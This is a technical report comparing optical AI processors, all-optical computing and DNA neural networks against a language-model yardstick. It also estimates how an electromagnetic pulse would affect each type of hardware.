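Lightmatter's processor has enough raw speed for the yardstick model, which needs 16 billion operations per token. It could in principle produce about 4,000 tokens a second. But its four cores hold only 65,536 weights at a time, so the electronics would have to load about 122,000 sets of weights for every token. To reach that speed for a single user, memory would also have to supply all 16 GB of weights for each token, or about 65 terabytes a second.

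Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, argue that memory is the main constraint on all hardware for language models. By their figures, reading 64 bits from memory outside a chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an arithmetic operation takes only a few. For one token of the yardstick model, fetching the weights would take 2.6 to 5.2 joules. The arithmetic would take about 0.05 joules at 3 picojoules an operation, so eliminating its energy use entirely would save no more than about 2%. These figures are for an older generation of chips, and the memory beside current AI processors uses less energy. Serving many users at once also reduces the energy per token, because they can share each reading of the weights. But optical multiplication still saves energy only on the arithmetic, which often uses less energy than reading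 memory does.

Long conversations require even more memory. Patel and Singh calculate that LLaMA-3 8B, which is the same size as the yardstick model, needs another 17.2 GB to keep track of 128,000 tokens of text. Lightmatter's processor stores none of this data optically.

### Microsoft's optical loop

Microsoft's machine avoids most of the conversions between analog and digital by sending the same signal round a loop many times. It represents 16 numbers by the brightness of 16 tiny green lights called microLEDs. Each light's resting brightness stands for zero, so a dimmer light can represent a negative number.

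Lenses spread the light from each LED along one row of a liquid-crystal panel. Each patch of the panel reflects a fraction of its light, and this fraction is the weight. Other lenses gather the light from each column onto a photodetector, which adds it up. A second panel handles the negative weights, and an electronic circuit subtracts the second panel's results from the first's.

The signal is now a voltage. Electronic circuits apply the nonlinear function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They then combine the result with the original input and use the combined signal to drive the LEDs again. One trip round the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. The signal keeps going round until it stops changing, and a converter reads out the answer only at the end.

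A simple example shows why this tolerates noise. A calculation starts at 0 and, at each step, halves the number and adds 1, which gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, settling at 2. If noise adds 0.2, the error shrinks to 0.1 after one step and 0.05 after another. Analog machines are always somewhat noisy, so this tolerance is a considerable advantage.

Kalinin and colleagues tested the machine on two standard collections of small images. With 256 weights of 9 bits each, it recognised handwritten digits with about 95% accuracy and items of clothing with about 86%. They then ran 16 such networks one after another, for a total of 4,096 weights, and the accuracies rose to about 98% and 89%. These results are slightly better than those of simple conventional networks of the same size.

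However, a digital computer did most of the arithmetic. In the smaller network, it used 12,544 weights to reduce each image from 784 pixels to 16 numbers, then another 160 weights to turn the loop's output into scores for ten categories. Only about 2% of the weights were in the optical loop. Microsoft also used the machine to reconstruct part of a test image for medical scanners and to choose which financial transactions to settle, but these are optimisation problems, not neural networks.

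The loop performs about 26 billion operations a second, a twelfth of what the yardstick model needs to produce 20 tokens a second. Storage is a much larger problem, since the yardstick model has 31 million times as many weights as the machine can hold at once. The model would also have to be redesigned and retrained, because the loop suits equilibrium networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly until the output settles, whereas most language models pass each token through a fixed series of different layers.

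Kalinin and colleagues hope to build machines with 100 million to 2 billion weights by combining many optical modules, each about 4 cm across. They estimate that a machine with 100 million weights would use 807 watts, 660 for the amplifiers behind the photodetectors and 147 for the LEDs. The estimate assumes that the LEDs convert 30% of their power into light, so only about 44 of the 807 watts would become light. At the same density, the yardstick model would need about 4,000 modules.

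The projected efficiency is 500 trillion operations per joule, more than 100 times that of a good GPU. Reaching it would require a loop that runs 40 times as fast as the present one and optics far smaller than the prototype's. Even then, the nonlinear step would remain electronic. Kalinin and colleagues explain that optical versions of that step typically need intense light, and that an all-optical loop generally requires path lengths accurate to about a wavelength.

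### What a pulse would do to these machines

Nobody appears to have published an electromagnetic pulse test of an optical AI processor, although some companies advertise optical computing as immune to electromagnetic interference. The effects of a pulse therefore have to be inferred from the processor's parts.

| Step | Lightmatter | Microsoft | Likely weak point in a pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing weights | Electronic memory | Liquid-crystal panels and their drivers | Memory, driver circuits |
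| Producing light | Lasers | LEDs | Power supply and wiring |
| Encoding inputs | Converters and modulators | Amplifiers that drive the LEDs | Voltages that set the brightness |
| Multiplying | Interferometers or electronic circuits (accounts differ) | Reflection from the panels | Control voltages, not the light |
| Detecting and adding | Photodetectors and amplifiers, or electronic circuits | Photodetectors and amplifiers | Amplifier inputs |
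| Nonlinear function | Digital circuits | Analog circuits | The circuits themselves |
| Reading the result | Analog-to-digital converters | Analog-to-digital converters, at the end | The converters |

The lenses, glass and other non-conducting optical parts should survive easily, but every row of the table also lists electronics. Some researchers have designed modulators to withstand strong pulses, and others hope to eliminate electronics altogether, but neither of these machines has such modulators or runs without electronics.

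Lightmatter mounts its processor on a card that plugs into a server with ordinary circuit boards and two Intel processors. The server's boards might break first, as circuit boards did in Camp and Garbe's tests.

Analog computing may make upset more likely. A digital circuit treats every voltage within a certain range as a 1, so a small disturbance need not change the result. In an analog circuit, any disturbance changes the number. If a signal with a range of one volt has 9 bits of precision, each step is only about 2 millivolts. Inside the military metal barrier, where an E1 pulse falls to about 5 volts per metre, a conductor 1 cm long could pick up 50 millivolts. That would not upset a digital chip, but it is about 25 steps of the analog signal.

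This is a worst case, because a chip's package and nearby metal would provide some shielding. Many analog circuits, including Microsoft's amplifiers, also carry each signal as the difference between two wires, which cancels a disturbance that affects both equally.

The two machines would probably respond differently to a brief upset. In Microsoft's machine, the E1 pulse would last for only a few trips round the loop, and the signal might settle back to the right answer before the converter finished reading it. This would not help if the pulse changed the amplifier settings or the weights on the panels. Lightmatter's processor has no such loop, so an error in one layer would pass into the next. A language model might then output a wrong word and continue without any sign of a fault.

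### Optical processors in 2026

Optical processors have continued to improve, but their successes are still with small networks. In *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026) multiply by means of an algebraic identity:

(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab

For a = 3 and b = 2, this gives 25 − 1 = 24, which is four times 6. Each cell of their chip measures the two squares with light and subtracts one from the other. Both numbers can change at every step, which suits attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. The chip has classified images and generated content with a Transformer, the kind of network behind modern chatbots. But its heaters can change setting only 12,500 times a second, and each cell multiplies four pairs of numbers at a time. One cell would need nearly two days to compute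 a single token of the yardstick model. The team used heaters to keep costs down and expects faster components to do much better.

*A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) reports a test with BERT-mini, a language model of about 11 million parameters. A 16 × 16 optical core computed the main matrix products, a small block at a time, and the model sorted news articles into categories with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 93.0% on electronics. This is a good result for an analog device, but the yardstick model is about 700 times as large as BERT-mini.

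Hamerly's conference abstract, *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor*, reports a larger core from the company Opticore. The 256 × 256 processor computes with up to 7 bits of precision at 20 billion samples a second. It streams the weights through the chip instead of storing them there, which could make new ones easier to load. These are the company's own figures.

Other optical processors are not meant for language models. *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) describes PACE, a 64 × 64 processor that the company Lightelligence designed for optimisation problems such as those in logistics. PACE repeatedly multiplies a list of 64 ones and zeros by a matrix, and electronic circuits compare each result with a threshold to produce the next list. Lightelligence reports that it solves one type of problem in five nanoseconds,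 500 times as fast as the best GPU-based systems.

Comparisons with AI GPUs are less favourable. Chemnitz estimated that Lightmatter's processor was three times as fast as Nvidia's A100 and ten times as energy-efficient, and that it performed about as well as the later H100. Yet Kalinin and colleagues put the H100's efficiency at up to 4.5 trillion operations per joule at 8-bit precision, about five times Lightmatter's 0.84 trillion. This ratio is approximate because the figures are for different number formats, but it is difficult to reconcile with Chemnitz's estimate. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin generations have also surpassed the H100.

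An A100 can already run the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is almost as large as the yardstick model. Ning and colleagues cite a speed of about 32 tokens a second on a card rated at 250 watts. None of the optical processors described here has run a model of that size. Patel and Singh conclude that photonic computing is promising but "not yet production-ready at frontier scale".

Lightmatter's own plans are consistent with this. The company expects a complete optical computing system in 2030 or later. Its current business is optical links, which it planned to put into production use in 2026.

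### Optical links between electronic chips

An optical link carries data between chips, through a fibre or a channel in the chip package, but does no arithmetic. Converters at both ends turn electrical signals into light and back, and the chips can be ordinary GPUs. Nvidia and Intel are pursuing this combination of electronic computing and optical communication, according to heise online.

The demand comes from the size of AI clusters, in which chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Lightmatter advertises up to 114 trillion bits a second for its links, enough to transfer all the yardstick model's weights in about a millisecond. The company plans to put the optical converters in the same package as the processors in 2027.

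These links may be more useful than optical arithmetic for protection against a pulse. Three metres of unshielded copper cable could pick up as much as 150,000 volts from the standard E1 pulse, according to the simple formula for coupling, although the shielding on a real cable would reduce this greatly. A metal-free fibre of the same length would pick up nothing. Replacing electronic multipliers with optical ones removes only the much shorter conductors inside a chip. The converters at each end of a link would still be vulnerable, as would the copper cables that bring power to every rack.

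## Optical parts built to survive a pulse, and all-optical computers

A pulse could disturb an optical computer by acting on the glass and crystals its light travels through. These materials are full of charged particles, which a strong field shifts slightly, and in some crystals the shift changes the light enough to matter. Engineers use this effect to write signals onto light, and a pulse could alter the light in the same way. The usual argument that optical hardware is immune leaves out this effect. It relies on the fact that photons carry no electric charge, so an outside field cannot deflect a beam of light or induce a current in it.

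### What 50,000 volts per metre does to a crystal

A material's refractive index measures how much it slows light. In lithium niobate, a transparent crystal common in optical modulators, the index changes in proportion to the electric field. Physicists call this the Pockels effect, the simplest form of the electro-optic effect:

Δn = ½ × n³ × r × E

Here n is the normal index, about 2.14 for infrared light, and r is the crystal's sensitivity, about 31 trillionths of a metre per volt along its most responsive axis. In the 50,000 V/m of the standard E1 pulse, the index changes by only 0.0000076. But a centimetre of crystal contains about 14,000 wavelengths of light, so the change adds up. It shifts the light's phase, or position in the wave cycle, by this amount:

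phase shift = 2π × Δn × length ÷ wavelength

For 1 cm of crystal and a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, the phase shift is about 0.3 radian, or 18°. This shift in one path of an interferometer would change a weight from 0 to −0.31, which is a serious error.

The actual error might be much smaller. If both paths cross the same length of crystal in the same orientation, the pulse delays both beams equally and the weight stays the same. Charges inside the crystal also shift and create an opposing field, which weakens the field inside. In a thin wafer at right angles to the pulse's field, the field inside is about 1/28 of the field outside, and the phase shift falls to 0.01 radian. A field parallel to the wafer enters at almost full strength, so the error depends heavily on which way the chip faces.

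The index returns to normal when the field disappears, so the pulse causes a brief error. Permanent damage to the crystal is unlikely, since reversing the alignment of the charges in ordinary lithium niobate takes roughly 20 million V/m, 400 times the field of the pulse. Ordinary glass has no Pockels effect, and its remaining response to such a field is millions of times weaker.

### The gold electrodes of a modulator

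A commercial modulator is harder to protect than a bare crystal because it has metal electrodes, which sit only micrometres apart so that a few volts can produce a strong field between them. *Disruption and Damage of an Electrooptic Modulator by Pulsed Microwaves* reports a test at the US Naval Research Laboratory in which Schermer, Bucholtz and colleagues sent microwave pulses straight into the electrical input of a lithium niobate modulator.

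Pulses of more than a few watts disrupted the modulator. The amount of light it let through stayed wrong after each pulse ended, and the error took about 300 microseconds to fall to a third of its peak. The error grew with the pulse's energy, so the team suspected heating. The modulator survived 10,000 pulses of 200 watts, each lasting 20 microseconds. When the team doubled the pulse length, a spark between the electrodes destroyed part of the gold strip, and the resulting short circuit melted more of it.

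Schermer and colleagues estimate that the field between the electrodes reached 11 million V/m, which is only about 143 volts across the 13-micrometre gap. By the rough coupling formula, a 3 mm wire could pick up that much from the standard E1 pulse. This does not prove that E1 would destroy the modulator, because E1 is more than a thousand times shorter than the destructive pulses and would deliver much less heat. Still, the electrodes turn a modest voltage into a field that the crystal would not otherwise be exposed to.

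### DARPA's receiver without metal

Most research on pulse-proof optics has been for radio receivers, which are difficult to shield. As the U.S. Navy explained in a 2012 call for proposals, *Electromagnetic-Attack-Resistant Electro-Optic Modulator*, a metal connection that lets in the antenna's signal also lets in a pulse. Devices called limiters can block the surge, but the beginning of a pulse leaks past them.

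DARPA (2007), the US military's advanced research agency, sought proposals for a microwave receiver front end that could withstand high-energy exposure without losing sensitivity, bandwidth or dynamic range. The front end is the first stage of a receiver and takes in the signal from the air. DARPA named the programme EMPiRE, short for Electromagnetic Pulse Tolerant Microwave Receiver Front-End.

One of its projects was at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *OEwaves to develop wideband electro-optic modulator for EMP-resistant RF receivers* (2008), OEwaves was to build a modulator for the university and combine it with an antenna that contained no metal. The patent *Non-electronic radio frequency front-end with immunity to electromagnetic pulse damage* covers this kind of design. A block of non-conducting material replaces the metal antenna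 and concentrates the incoming radio wave. The wave's field changes the refractive index of an electro-optic crystal, which alters the light passing through it. An optical fibre carries the light to ordinary electronics some distance away.

OEwaves used a crystal disc in which light circles just inside the rim, an arrangement called a "whispering gallery". The light goes round many times, so even a very weak radio signal has a measurable effect. This sensitivity suggests that a strong pulse would drown out the signal while the pulse lasted, even if it damaged nothing.

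Matsko, Savchenkov and colleagues at OEwaves calculated in *On the Sensitivity of All-Dielectric Microwave Photonic Receivers* (2010) that such a receiver could be about as sensitive as a conventional one. That September, *OEwaves to Develop EMP-Immune Receiver Under DARPA Contract* (2010) announced a second contract, this time directly from DARPA, for a compact all-dielectric receiver. No results from that contract seem to be public.

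There is better evidence that the basic idea works. In *Design of All-Dielectric Resonant Metasurface Receiver for Millimeter-Wave Front-Ends*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier all-dielectric device that detected a 7.38 GHz signal with reasonable sensitivity. They say it is immune to high-power microwaves, but it was not designed for the shorter millimetre waves, so they propose a new version. Researchers are still publishing designs for the front end nineteen years after DARPA's call.

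An antenna without metal still has electronics at the other end of the fibre. Another patent, *Microwave receiver front-end assembly and array*, places the laser and photodetector inside an enclosure that tolerates electromagnetic radiation. The design still needs a shield, but the optics let the designer move the delicate parts behind it.

### The Navy's search for a tougher modulator

The Navy's 2012 call asked for a modulator that could survive pulses with a peak power of 10 kilowatts and recover in much less than a millisecond. Ten kilowatts is 50 times the power that destroyed the modulator in Schermer's test. The Navy noted that pulses of as little as 100 watts could damage existing high-speed modulators.

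At least two companies won contracts in 2013. TIPD, in Tucson, received $80,000 for *Electromagnetic-Attack-Resistant EO Polymer/Sol-gel Modulator* (2013). In its summary, TIPD said that commercial modulators cannot withstand 10 kW pulses and proposed a plastic modulator with a glass-like coating that resists sparks. Photonic Systems, in Massachusetts, chose a modified lithium niobate modulator. In *Electromagnetic-Attack-Resistant Modulator* (2013), it promised protection against nuclear pulses and microwave weapons, with recovery in about 250 microseconds. Schermer's unhardened modulator recovered almost as quickly from weaker pulses, so the main improvement would have been surviving the attack.

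These figures are goals in proposals, and neither company seems to have published a test of a finished device. The first phase of TIPD's contract paid mainly for design, modelling and measurements of materials. In *High Performance Electro-optic Modulator Designed for Military Aircraft* (2025), the Navy asked for a modulator that could work mounted directly on an aircraft's antenna, though its stated concern was the operating environment, not a pulse.

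A data centre needs such parts less than a warship does, because its modulators can sit behind the same steel as its processors. A hardened modulator would mainly help if the site depended on a satellite or radio link, and the modulator would still need an electrical input.

### Computing with light alone

A computer without electrical signals needs a way for one beam of light to control another. It also needs memory to hold results between steps, and amplifiers, because every mirror, splitter and fibre loses some light. The light comes from lasers, nearly all of which run on electricity.

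*All-optical computing with beyond 100-GHz clock rates* (Li, Parto and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) that does its main calculation with light. The machine is a recurrent neural network, which combines each new input with the results of earlier steps. The strength of each laser pulse represents a number, and one pulse enters per clock cycle.

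The pulses travel round a loop of optical fibre. On each trip, an interferometer with one longer path combines weighted pulses from different times. The pulses then pass through a lithium niobate waveguide, a narrow channel that confines the light, where some of the light in a strong pulse changes to half its original wavelength. A stronger pulse loses a larger fraction of its light this way, so the output at the original wavelength levels off. This gives the network its nonlinear function without a transistor. A second interferometer combines the results into an output.

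Li and colleagues first had the machine sort noisy waves into four shapes: sine, square, triangle and sawtooth. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. At 10 billion pulses a second (10 GHz), twice the clock rate of a fast electronic processor, the machine was right 97.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 92% at 50 GHz and 58% at 100 GHz. A much simpler version without the nonlinear waveguide scored 62% at 10 GHz, which is better than the full network did at 100 GHz, the speed in the paper's title. Li and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to imperfect timing of the input pulses, overlap between neighbouring pulses and the limited bandwidth of the waveguide.

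They also tested the machine on signals that were already optical. It distinguished three pulse patterns from a tiny ring-shaped light source with 95.6% accuracy in under 100 nanoseconds. This task is difficult for electronics because the patterns change too fast. The machine also predicted the next value of simple waves at 10 GHz. Using random noise from an optical amplifier, it generated small pictures of the handwritten digit seven, but it struggled to produce good pictures of several different digits.

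The machine performs seven multiply-add operations per clock cycle, or 70 billion a second at 10 GHz. The yardstick model needs 8 billion per token, so by speed alone the machine could produce about nine tokens a second. But it reuses the same few weights, which are voltages.

| Task | What the light does | Electronic equipment involved |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pulses carry the numbers | Waveform generator and modulators, for the artificial test signals |
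| Weights | Pulses combine in interferometers | Voltage supplies for lithium niobate modulators |
| Nonlinear function | Strong light changes wavelength | Heater and temperature controller |
| Memory | Pulses circulate in fibre | Photodetectors and controllers that stabilise the light's phase |
| Amplification | Amplifiers strengthen the pulses | Power supplies |
| Result | Pulses leave the machine | Photodetector, oscilloscope and, for sorting, a digital computer |

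The data path can fairly be called all-optical, but a pulse could stop the machine by disrupting any of the equipment in the right-hand column. The modulators that hold the weights are commercial lithium niobate devices, like the one Schermer's team damaged. The optical signals might recover sooner than the equipment. The standard E1 pulse lasts about as long as light takes to go once round the shorter of Li and colleagues' two loops, so it could disturb every number in the loop. In the sorting tasks, old signals fade after a few trips, and these errors would fade with them. But if the pulse upset the phase controllers, the calculation would stay wrong until they recovered.

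### Why light is hard to store

Light can't be held in place like the charge in an electronic memory cell, so an optical memory has to keep it circulating or use it to change a material. The simplest way to circulate it is in a fibre loop, but some light escapes on every trip. If a loop loses a tenth of its light each time, only about a tenth is left after 22 trips, which would take about half a microsecond in the shorter Caltech loop, at 24 nanoseconds per trip. An amplifier can replace the lost light, but it adds noise, which changes the stored numbers over many trips.

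Light takes 453 nanoseconds to go once around the longer Caltech loop, which corresponds to about 90 metres of fibre. The loop held the 784 pixels of one picture. The yardstick model has 8 billion weights, about 10 million times as many. If each weight were a single pulse and the pulses followed one another at 100 GHz, they would fill 16,000 km of fibre. Light in good fibre loses half its power about every 15 km, so the loop would need hundreds of amplifiers.

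This also assumes that the strength of one pulse can represent a weight accurately enough. Storing the model's 128 billion bits as simple on-off pulses would be more reliable but would take about 260,000 km of fibre, or 2,600 km if the fibre carried 100 wavelengths at once. Li and colleagues want to speed up their machine by putting it on a chip, where light would take less than a nanosecond to go around the loop. But a loop that short would hold fewer than 100 pulses at 100 GHz, so the machine could store less.

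In his doctoral thesis, Gordon Li (2025) proves that coupled nonlinear optical resonators, devices that trap light, are Turing-complete, meaning they can in principle carry out any computation given enough memory.

The weights are fixed, so they do not have to circulate. A Blu-ray disc stores 25 GB as marks that a laser reads, which is enough for the yardstick model. But a fast drive reads only about 50 MB a second, so reading the weights for one token would take more than five minutes. The drive also needs a motor and electronics.

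Replacing the liquid-crystal panels in Microsoft's machine with a printed film of fixed grey patches could make all the weights available at once. With patches 10 micrometres wide, 8 billion weights would fit on 0.8 square metres of film, and a second film for negative weights would double that area. The plastic film would have no wires for a pulse to act on. The designer would still have to direct light accurately to billions of patches, and would have to replace the film to update the model.

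A film also cannot store the conversation, which changes with every token. By Patel and Singh's figures for a model of the same size, 1,000 tokens of text require about 134 megabytes of working memory. Stored as on-off pulses at 100 GHz, this data would fill roughly 2,200 km of fibre. The computer would also have to add new pulses for every token while keeping the old ones intact.

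## Neural networks made of DNA

Unlike light, which is fast but difficult to store, DNA can keep information for years without power, though computing with it usually takes hours. A DNA neural network is a small amount of salty water containing many kinds of short DNA strands. Researchers design the strands on a computer and order them from a manufacturer, so they need not come from any living thing. When the researchers add more strands as the input, the mixture reacts and then glows in a colour that indicates the answer.

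### Strand displacement

A DNA strand is a chain of units called bases, which come in four kinds: A, C, G and T. A pairs with T and C pairs with G, so two strands with matching sequences stick together as a double strand. According to *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a survey of physical neural computing, most molecular circuits rely on a four-step process called strand displacement.

1. At the start, two strands are paired, but one is longer than the other and a few of its bases stick out. This exposed end is the toehold.
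2. A free strand that matches the whole of the longer strand drifts into it and binds to the toehold.
3. The free strand competes with the old partner for the remaining bases. The boundary between them moves back and forth at random, a base at a time.
4. Once the free strand has paired with all the bases, the old partner floats away. It can then bind to a toehold on another molecule and displace a strand there.

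The strand that binds is the input and the strand that leaves is the output. The reaction needs no battery because it ends with more paired bases than it began with.

The reaction speeds up exponentially as the toehold gets longer, until the strands bind about as fast as they meet. *Scaling up molecular pattern recognition with DNA-based winner-take-all neural networks* (Cherry and Qian, 2018) used toeholds of five or seven bases, and the two extra bases made a reaction roughly 100 times faster.

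### Arithmetic with concentrations

A DNA network represents numbers by the concentrations of molecules, usually measured in nanomolar (nM). One nanomolar is about 600 billion molecules per millilitre. Cherry and Qian, for example, used 100 nM to stand for 1, so 3.6 nM of a particular molecule represented a weight of 0.036.

One of their small networks decides whether a nine-pixel picture looks more like an L or a T. Each letter fills five pixels of a 3 × 3 grid. Each pixel has its own input strand, which the experimenter adds only if the pixel is filled. An L with its last pixel missing shares four filled pixels with the complete L and two with the T.

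| Step | What happens | L | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | Each input strand releases 10 nM of product for every letter that includes its pixel | 4 × 10 nM | 2 × 10 nM |
| Add | Each letter's products turn into one common strand | 40 nM | 20 nM |
| Compare | L strands and T strands destroy each other in pairs | 20 nM | 0 |
| Restore | The surviving strands release a fixed amount of output | 50 nM | 0 |
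| Report | The output separates a dye from a molecule that keeps it dark | Glows | Stays dark |

The multiplication works because the input is not used up. After an input strand releases a product from a weight molecule, a "fuel" strand frees the input to react again. The input eventually converts all the weight molecules for its pixel, so the amount of product depends on the weight and not on the exact amount of input.

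The comparison, called winner-take-all, depends on a double-stranded molecule with a toehold at each end. An L strand can bind at one end and displace its way to the middle, but it falls off again if nothing binds at the other end. If a T strand arrives from the other end at the same time, the molecule splits in two and both strands become inactive. This must happen much faster than the next step, so these molecules have the longer toeholds.

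The comparison isn't perfect because a few of the losing strands reach the next step before they meet a partner, so the network works best when the two sums are far apart. Negative weights are also difficult because a concentration can't be less than zero, as *Pattern recognition in living cells through the lens of machine learning* points out. A network can use separate strands for negative numbers and subtract them, much as Microsoft's optical machine uses a second panel, but this requires more kinds of molecules.

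### From four neurons to nine digits

In *Neural network computation with DNA strand displacement cascades* (2011), Qian, Winfree and Bruck built a network of four artificial neurons, with 12 connections linking each neuron to the other three. The network used 112 different DNA strands, which formed 72 kinds of starting molecule, according to *Communicating Smartly in Molecular Communication Environments* (2025).

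The team tested the network with a guessing game. It stored four scientists as patterns of answers to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the scientist was British. A player thought of one of them and added DNA strands for some of the answers, and the network indicated which scientist fitted, or that the clues were insufficient or contradictory. Each question could be answered yes, answered no or left blank, giving 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Caltech reports that the team tried 27 of these and the network was right every time. The network took eight hours to respond and its molecules were used up in the process, so each new game needed a new tube.

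In 2018 Cherry and Qian used DNA neural networks to recognize handwritten digits. They reduced each picture to a 10 × 10 grid with exactly 20 filled pixels. One network used 40 weights to tell sixes from sevens. It classified all 36 test pictures correctly, including some that differed from the stored digit in up to 30 of the 100 pixels.

A larger network distinguished the digits from 1 to 9. The team arranged the digits in three rows and three columns, and used one set of reactions to identify the row and another to identify the column. A 4, for instance, was in the first row and first column. This method needed six comparison molecules, whereas comparing the nine sums directly would have needed 36, one for each pair. The complete system had 120 weights and 305 kinds of molecule, of which 225 were in the tube for any one picture.

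The network was right on all 99 test pictures, but Cherry and Qian had chosen them from pictures they calculated in advance it should be able to handle. Even in theory, its weights could identify only 47% of the digits in the standard collection. Of these, 48% had sums far enough apart for a reliable experiment, and the test pictures came from this group. The network could therefore be expected to work reliably on about 23% of handwritten digits. In the simpler task, 90% of sixes and sevens were in the reliable group.

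### Learning in the tube and recharging with heat

A conventional computer calculated the weights for both of these networks, and the researchers mixed the molecules to match. In September 2025 Cherry and Qian reported a network that forms its own weights from examples. Caltech's *DNA-Based Neural Network Learns from Examples to Solve Problems* describes a droplet with billions of DNA strands of more than a thousand types. *A profile in courage*, an online commentary, puts the number of types at about 1,200.

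The researchers train the network by adding the strands for a handwritten digit together with a label. The reactions activate molecules that link the digit's pixels to the label, and more examples activate more of these molecules. *DNA Circuits That Learn* (Huang and Noh, 2025) explains that the concentrations of the activated molecules then become the weights for classifying new pictures. The abstract of *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks* (Cherry and Qian, 2025) says that the same set of molecules can learn different sets of 100-pixel patterns. The weights no longer have to come from an electronic computer, although people still needed computers to design the strands.

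Huang and Noh list single use among the remaining limitations. Tianqi Song and Lulu Qian addressed this problem in a different system, which Caltech's *Heat-Rechargeable Design Powers Nanoscale Molecular Machines* (2025) compares to a compressed spring. Two strands would pair strongly, but a third blocks one of them. A catalyst strand removes the block, the two strands pair, and the energy they release drives the calculation. Heating the tube separates the strands. As it cools, they fold back into the blocked arrangement before they can pair with their strongest matches, and the network is ready for another input.

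The team used this method to run both a neural network and a logic circuit. The only waste is what remains of the input strands. How many recharges a large network could withstand is a separate question, but Hahn and Shih (2019), in *Thermal cycling of DNA devices via associative strand displacement*, observed no loss of function in simpler devices after 500 heating cycles.

### A network controlled by acidity

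Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a network whose connections depend on the acidity of the water (*Environment-adaptive molecular neural networks enabled by heterogeneous threshold DNA neuron*). Its weights include DNA switches that fold into an active shape only when the water is acidic enough. At neutral pH 7, some of the connections work and the network tells digits from letters. At pH 5, all 256 weighted connections work and it tells apart the characters 0, 9, A and Z in 64-pixel pictures.

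Xiong and colleagues report accuracies of 89% for the coarse task and 95% for the fine one, but these come from computer simulations with 800 test pictures. They tested 20 pictures in the actual DNA solution. The results followed the expected pattern, though 20 pictures are too few to establish an accuracy.

Other groups have worked with more categories. The review *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots* mentions a DNA network that sorted 144-bit inputs into 32 categories.

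### Comparison with the yardstick model

| Network | Inputs | Weights | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist game, 2011 | 4 questions | 12 | 8 hours |
| Nine digits, 2018 | 100 pixels | 120 | 24 hours or longer |
| Acidity-controlled, 2026 | 64 pixels | 256 | Minutes to hours, typical for DNA systems |
| Yardstick model | Text | 8 billion | 0.05 seconds per token |

The nine-digit network has 120 weights, so it performs the equivalent of at most 240 multiplications and additions in a day, which would take a clerk with an abacus four minutes. At the network's rate, one token of the yardstick model would take about 180,000 years, compared with 200 years on FLODAC, the computer made of air jets.

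DNA reactions can run in parallel, so a fairer comparison would use many tubes. A single tube could not hold all 8 billion kinds of weight molecule. In the network for sixes and sevens, each kind of weight molecule had an average concentration of 5 nM. At that concentration, 8 billion kinds would add up to 40 moles per litre. Even pure water has only about 55 moles per litre, and each weight molecule is more than a thousand times as heavy as a water molecule.

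If each tube held 120 weights, as in 2018, the model would need 67 million tubes. At 0.16 ml each, they would hold about 11,000 litres in total, which is not an unreasonable volume. But a language model of this size typically has around 32 layers that must run one after another. At a day per layer, generating one token would take about a month, even if someone could measure the results from millions of tubes and transfer them to the next layer instantly.

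### Physical limits and engineering limits

Some of this slowness is unavoidable because strands have to meet before they can react. For a strand surrounded by possible partners, the average wait is roughly:

time ≈ 1 ÷ (k × c)

Here c is the partners' concentration and k is a measure of how readily they react. For the fast comparison step, Cherry and Qian use a k of 2 million per molar per second, which gives a wait of 5 seconds at 100 nM. The slower steps have a k about 100 times smaller, so the wait at that concentration is about 8 minutes. In the six-and-seven network, each input strand was at only 5 nM, so the wait for a slow step is nearly three hours.

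Higher concentrations would speed up the network, but they would also speed up unwanted reactions. A strand may break loose without an input, which researchers call a leak, or bind to the wrong strand because its sequence is similar to the right one's. Huang and Noh expect both problems to grow as networks handle more categories and longer patterns. Designers can reduce them by making the sequences as different as possible and adding a few bases that hold the ends of double strands together. But the number of strand pairs that might interfere grows roughly with the square of the number of strands. Cherry told Caltech that fixing one problem in the learning network tended to create another, and that the project took seven years.

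Other delays are easier to remove. In *Accelerating DNA computing via freeze-thaw cycling*, a network that recognised eight digits took about 36 hours at 25°C. Three cycles of freezing and thawing, with a change in the salt, cut this to under 20 minutes. As water freezes, dissolved molecules crowd into the remaining liquid, where they meet more often. Xiong and colleagues suggest attaching the strands to a tiny scaffold for a similar reason. At 20 minutes per layer, the 32 layers would still take almost 11 hours.

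Design also involves a lot of trial and error. Jurinović, Mitra and colleagues (2025) write in *Design of DNA Strand Displacement Reactions* that reaction speeds are still hard to predict. Better models and dyes in more colours could help. Cherry and Qian's nine-digit network had six outputs, but they had only three usable dyes, so they had to run every experiment twice.

### What a pulse would do to the solution

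The standard E1 pulse carries 0.114 joules per square metre, so it would deliver about 0.00001 joules to 1 ml of solution with one square centimetre exposed. That would warm the solution by at most three millionths of a degree, as it would plain water. The actual warming would be smaller because the water would reflect some of the pulse and let some through.

A pulse could also affect the solution in ways other than heating, since DNA carries a negative charge and salty water conducts electricity. The solution is therefore not all-dielectric, but it has no thin insulating layer that a voltage could puncture, and the pulse is too short to move anything far. In a steady field of 50,000 volts per metre, DNA drifts through water at nearly 2 millimetres a second. During a pulse of tens of nanoseconds, it would move about 0.05 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. Collisions with water molecules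 move a short strand much further in the same time.

This is an inference from basic physics, not the result of a pulse test on a DNA network. Ordinary laboratory practice gives it some support. Biologists use millisecond electric pulses of more than a million volts per metre to put DNA into bacteria, and the DNA still works afterwards. Those pulses are much stronger and longer than E1, but the DNA is usually a large, stable loop rather than the mixture of short, reacting strands in a DNA network.

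A sustained microwave beam could do more harm because it heats water, as a microwave oven does. A steady field of 1,000 volts per metre carries about 0.27 watts per square centimetre and could warm the sample by up to 4°C a minute. If the solution became hot enough, the double strands of DNA would separate and the calculation would fail. Many ordinary computers would malfunction in such a field well before the solution got that hot.

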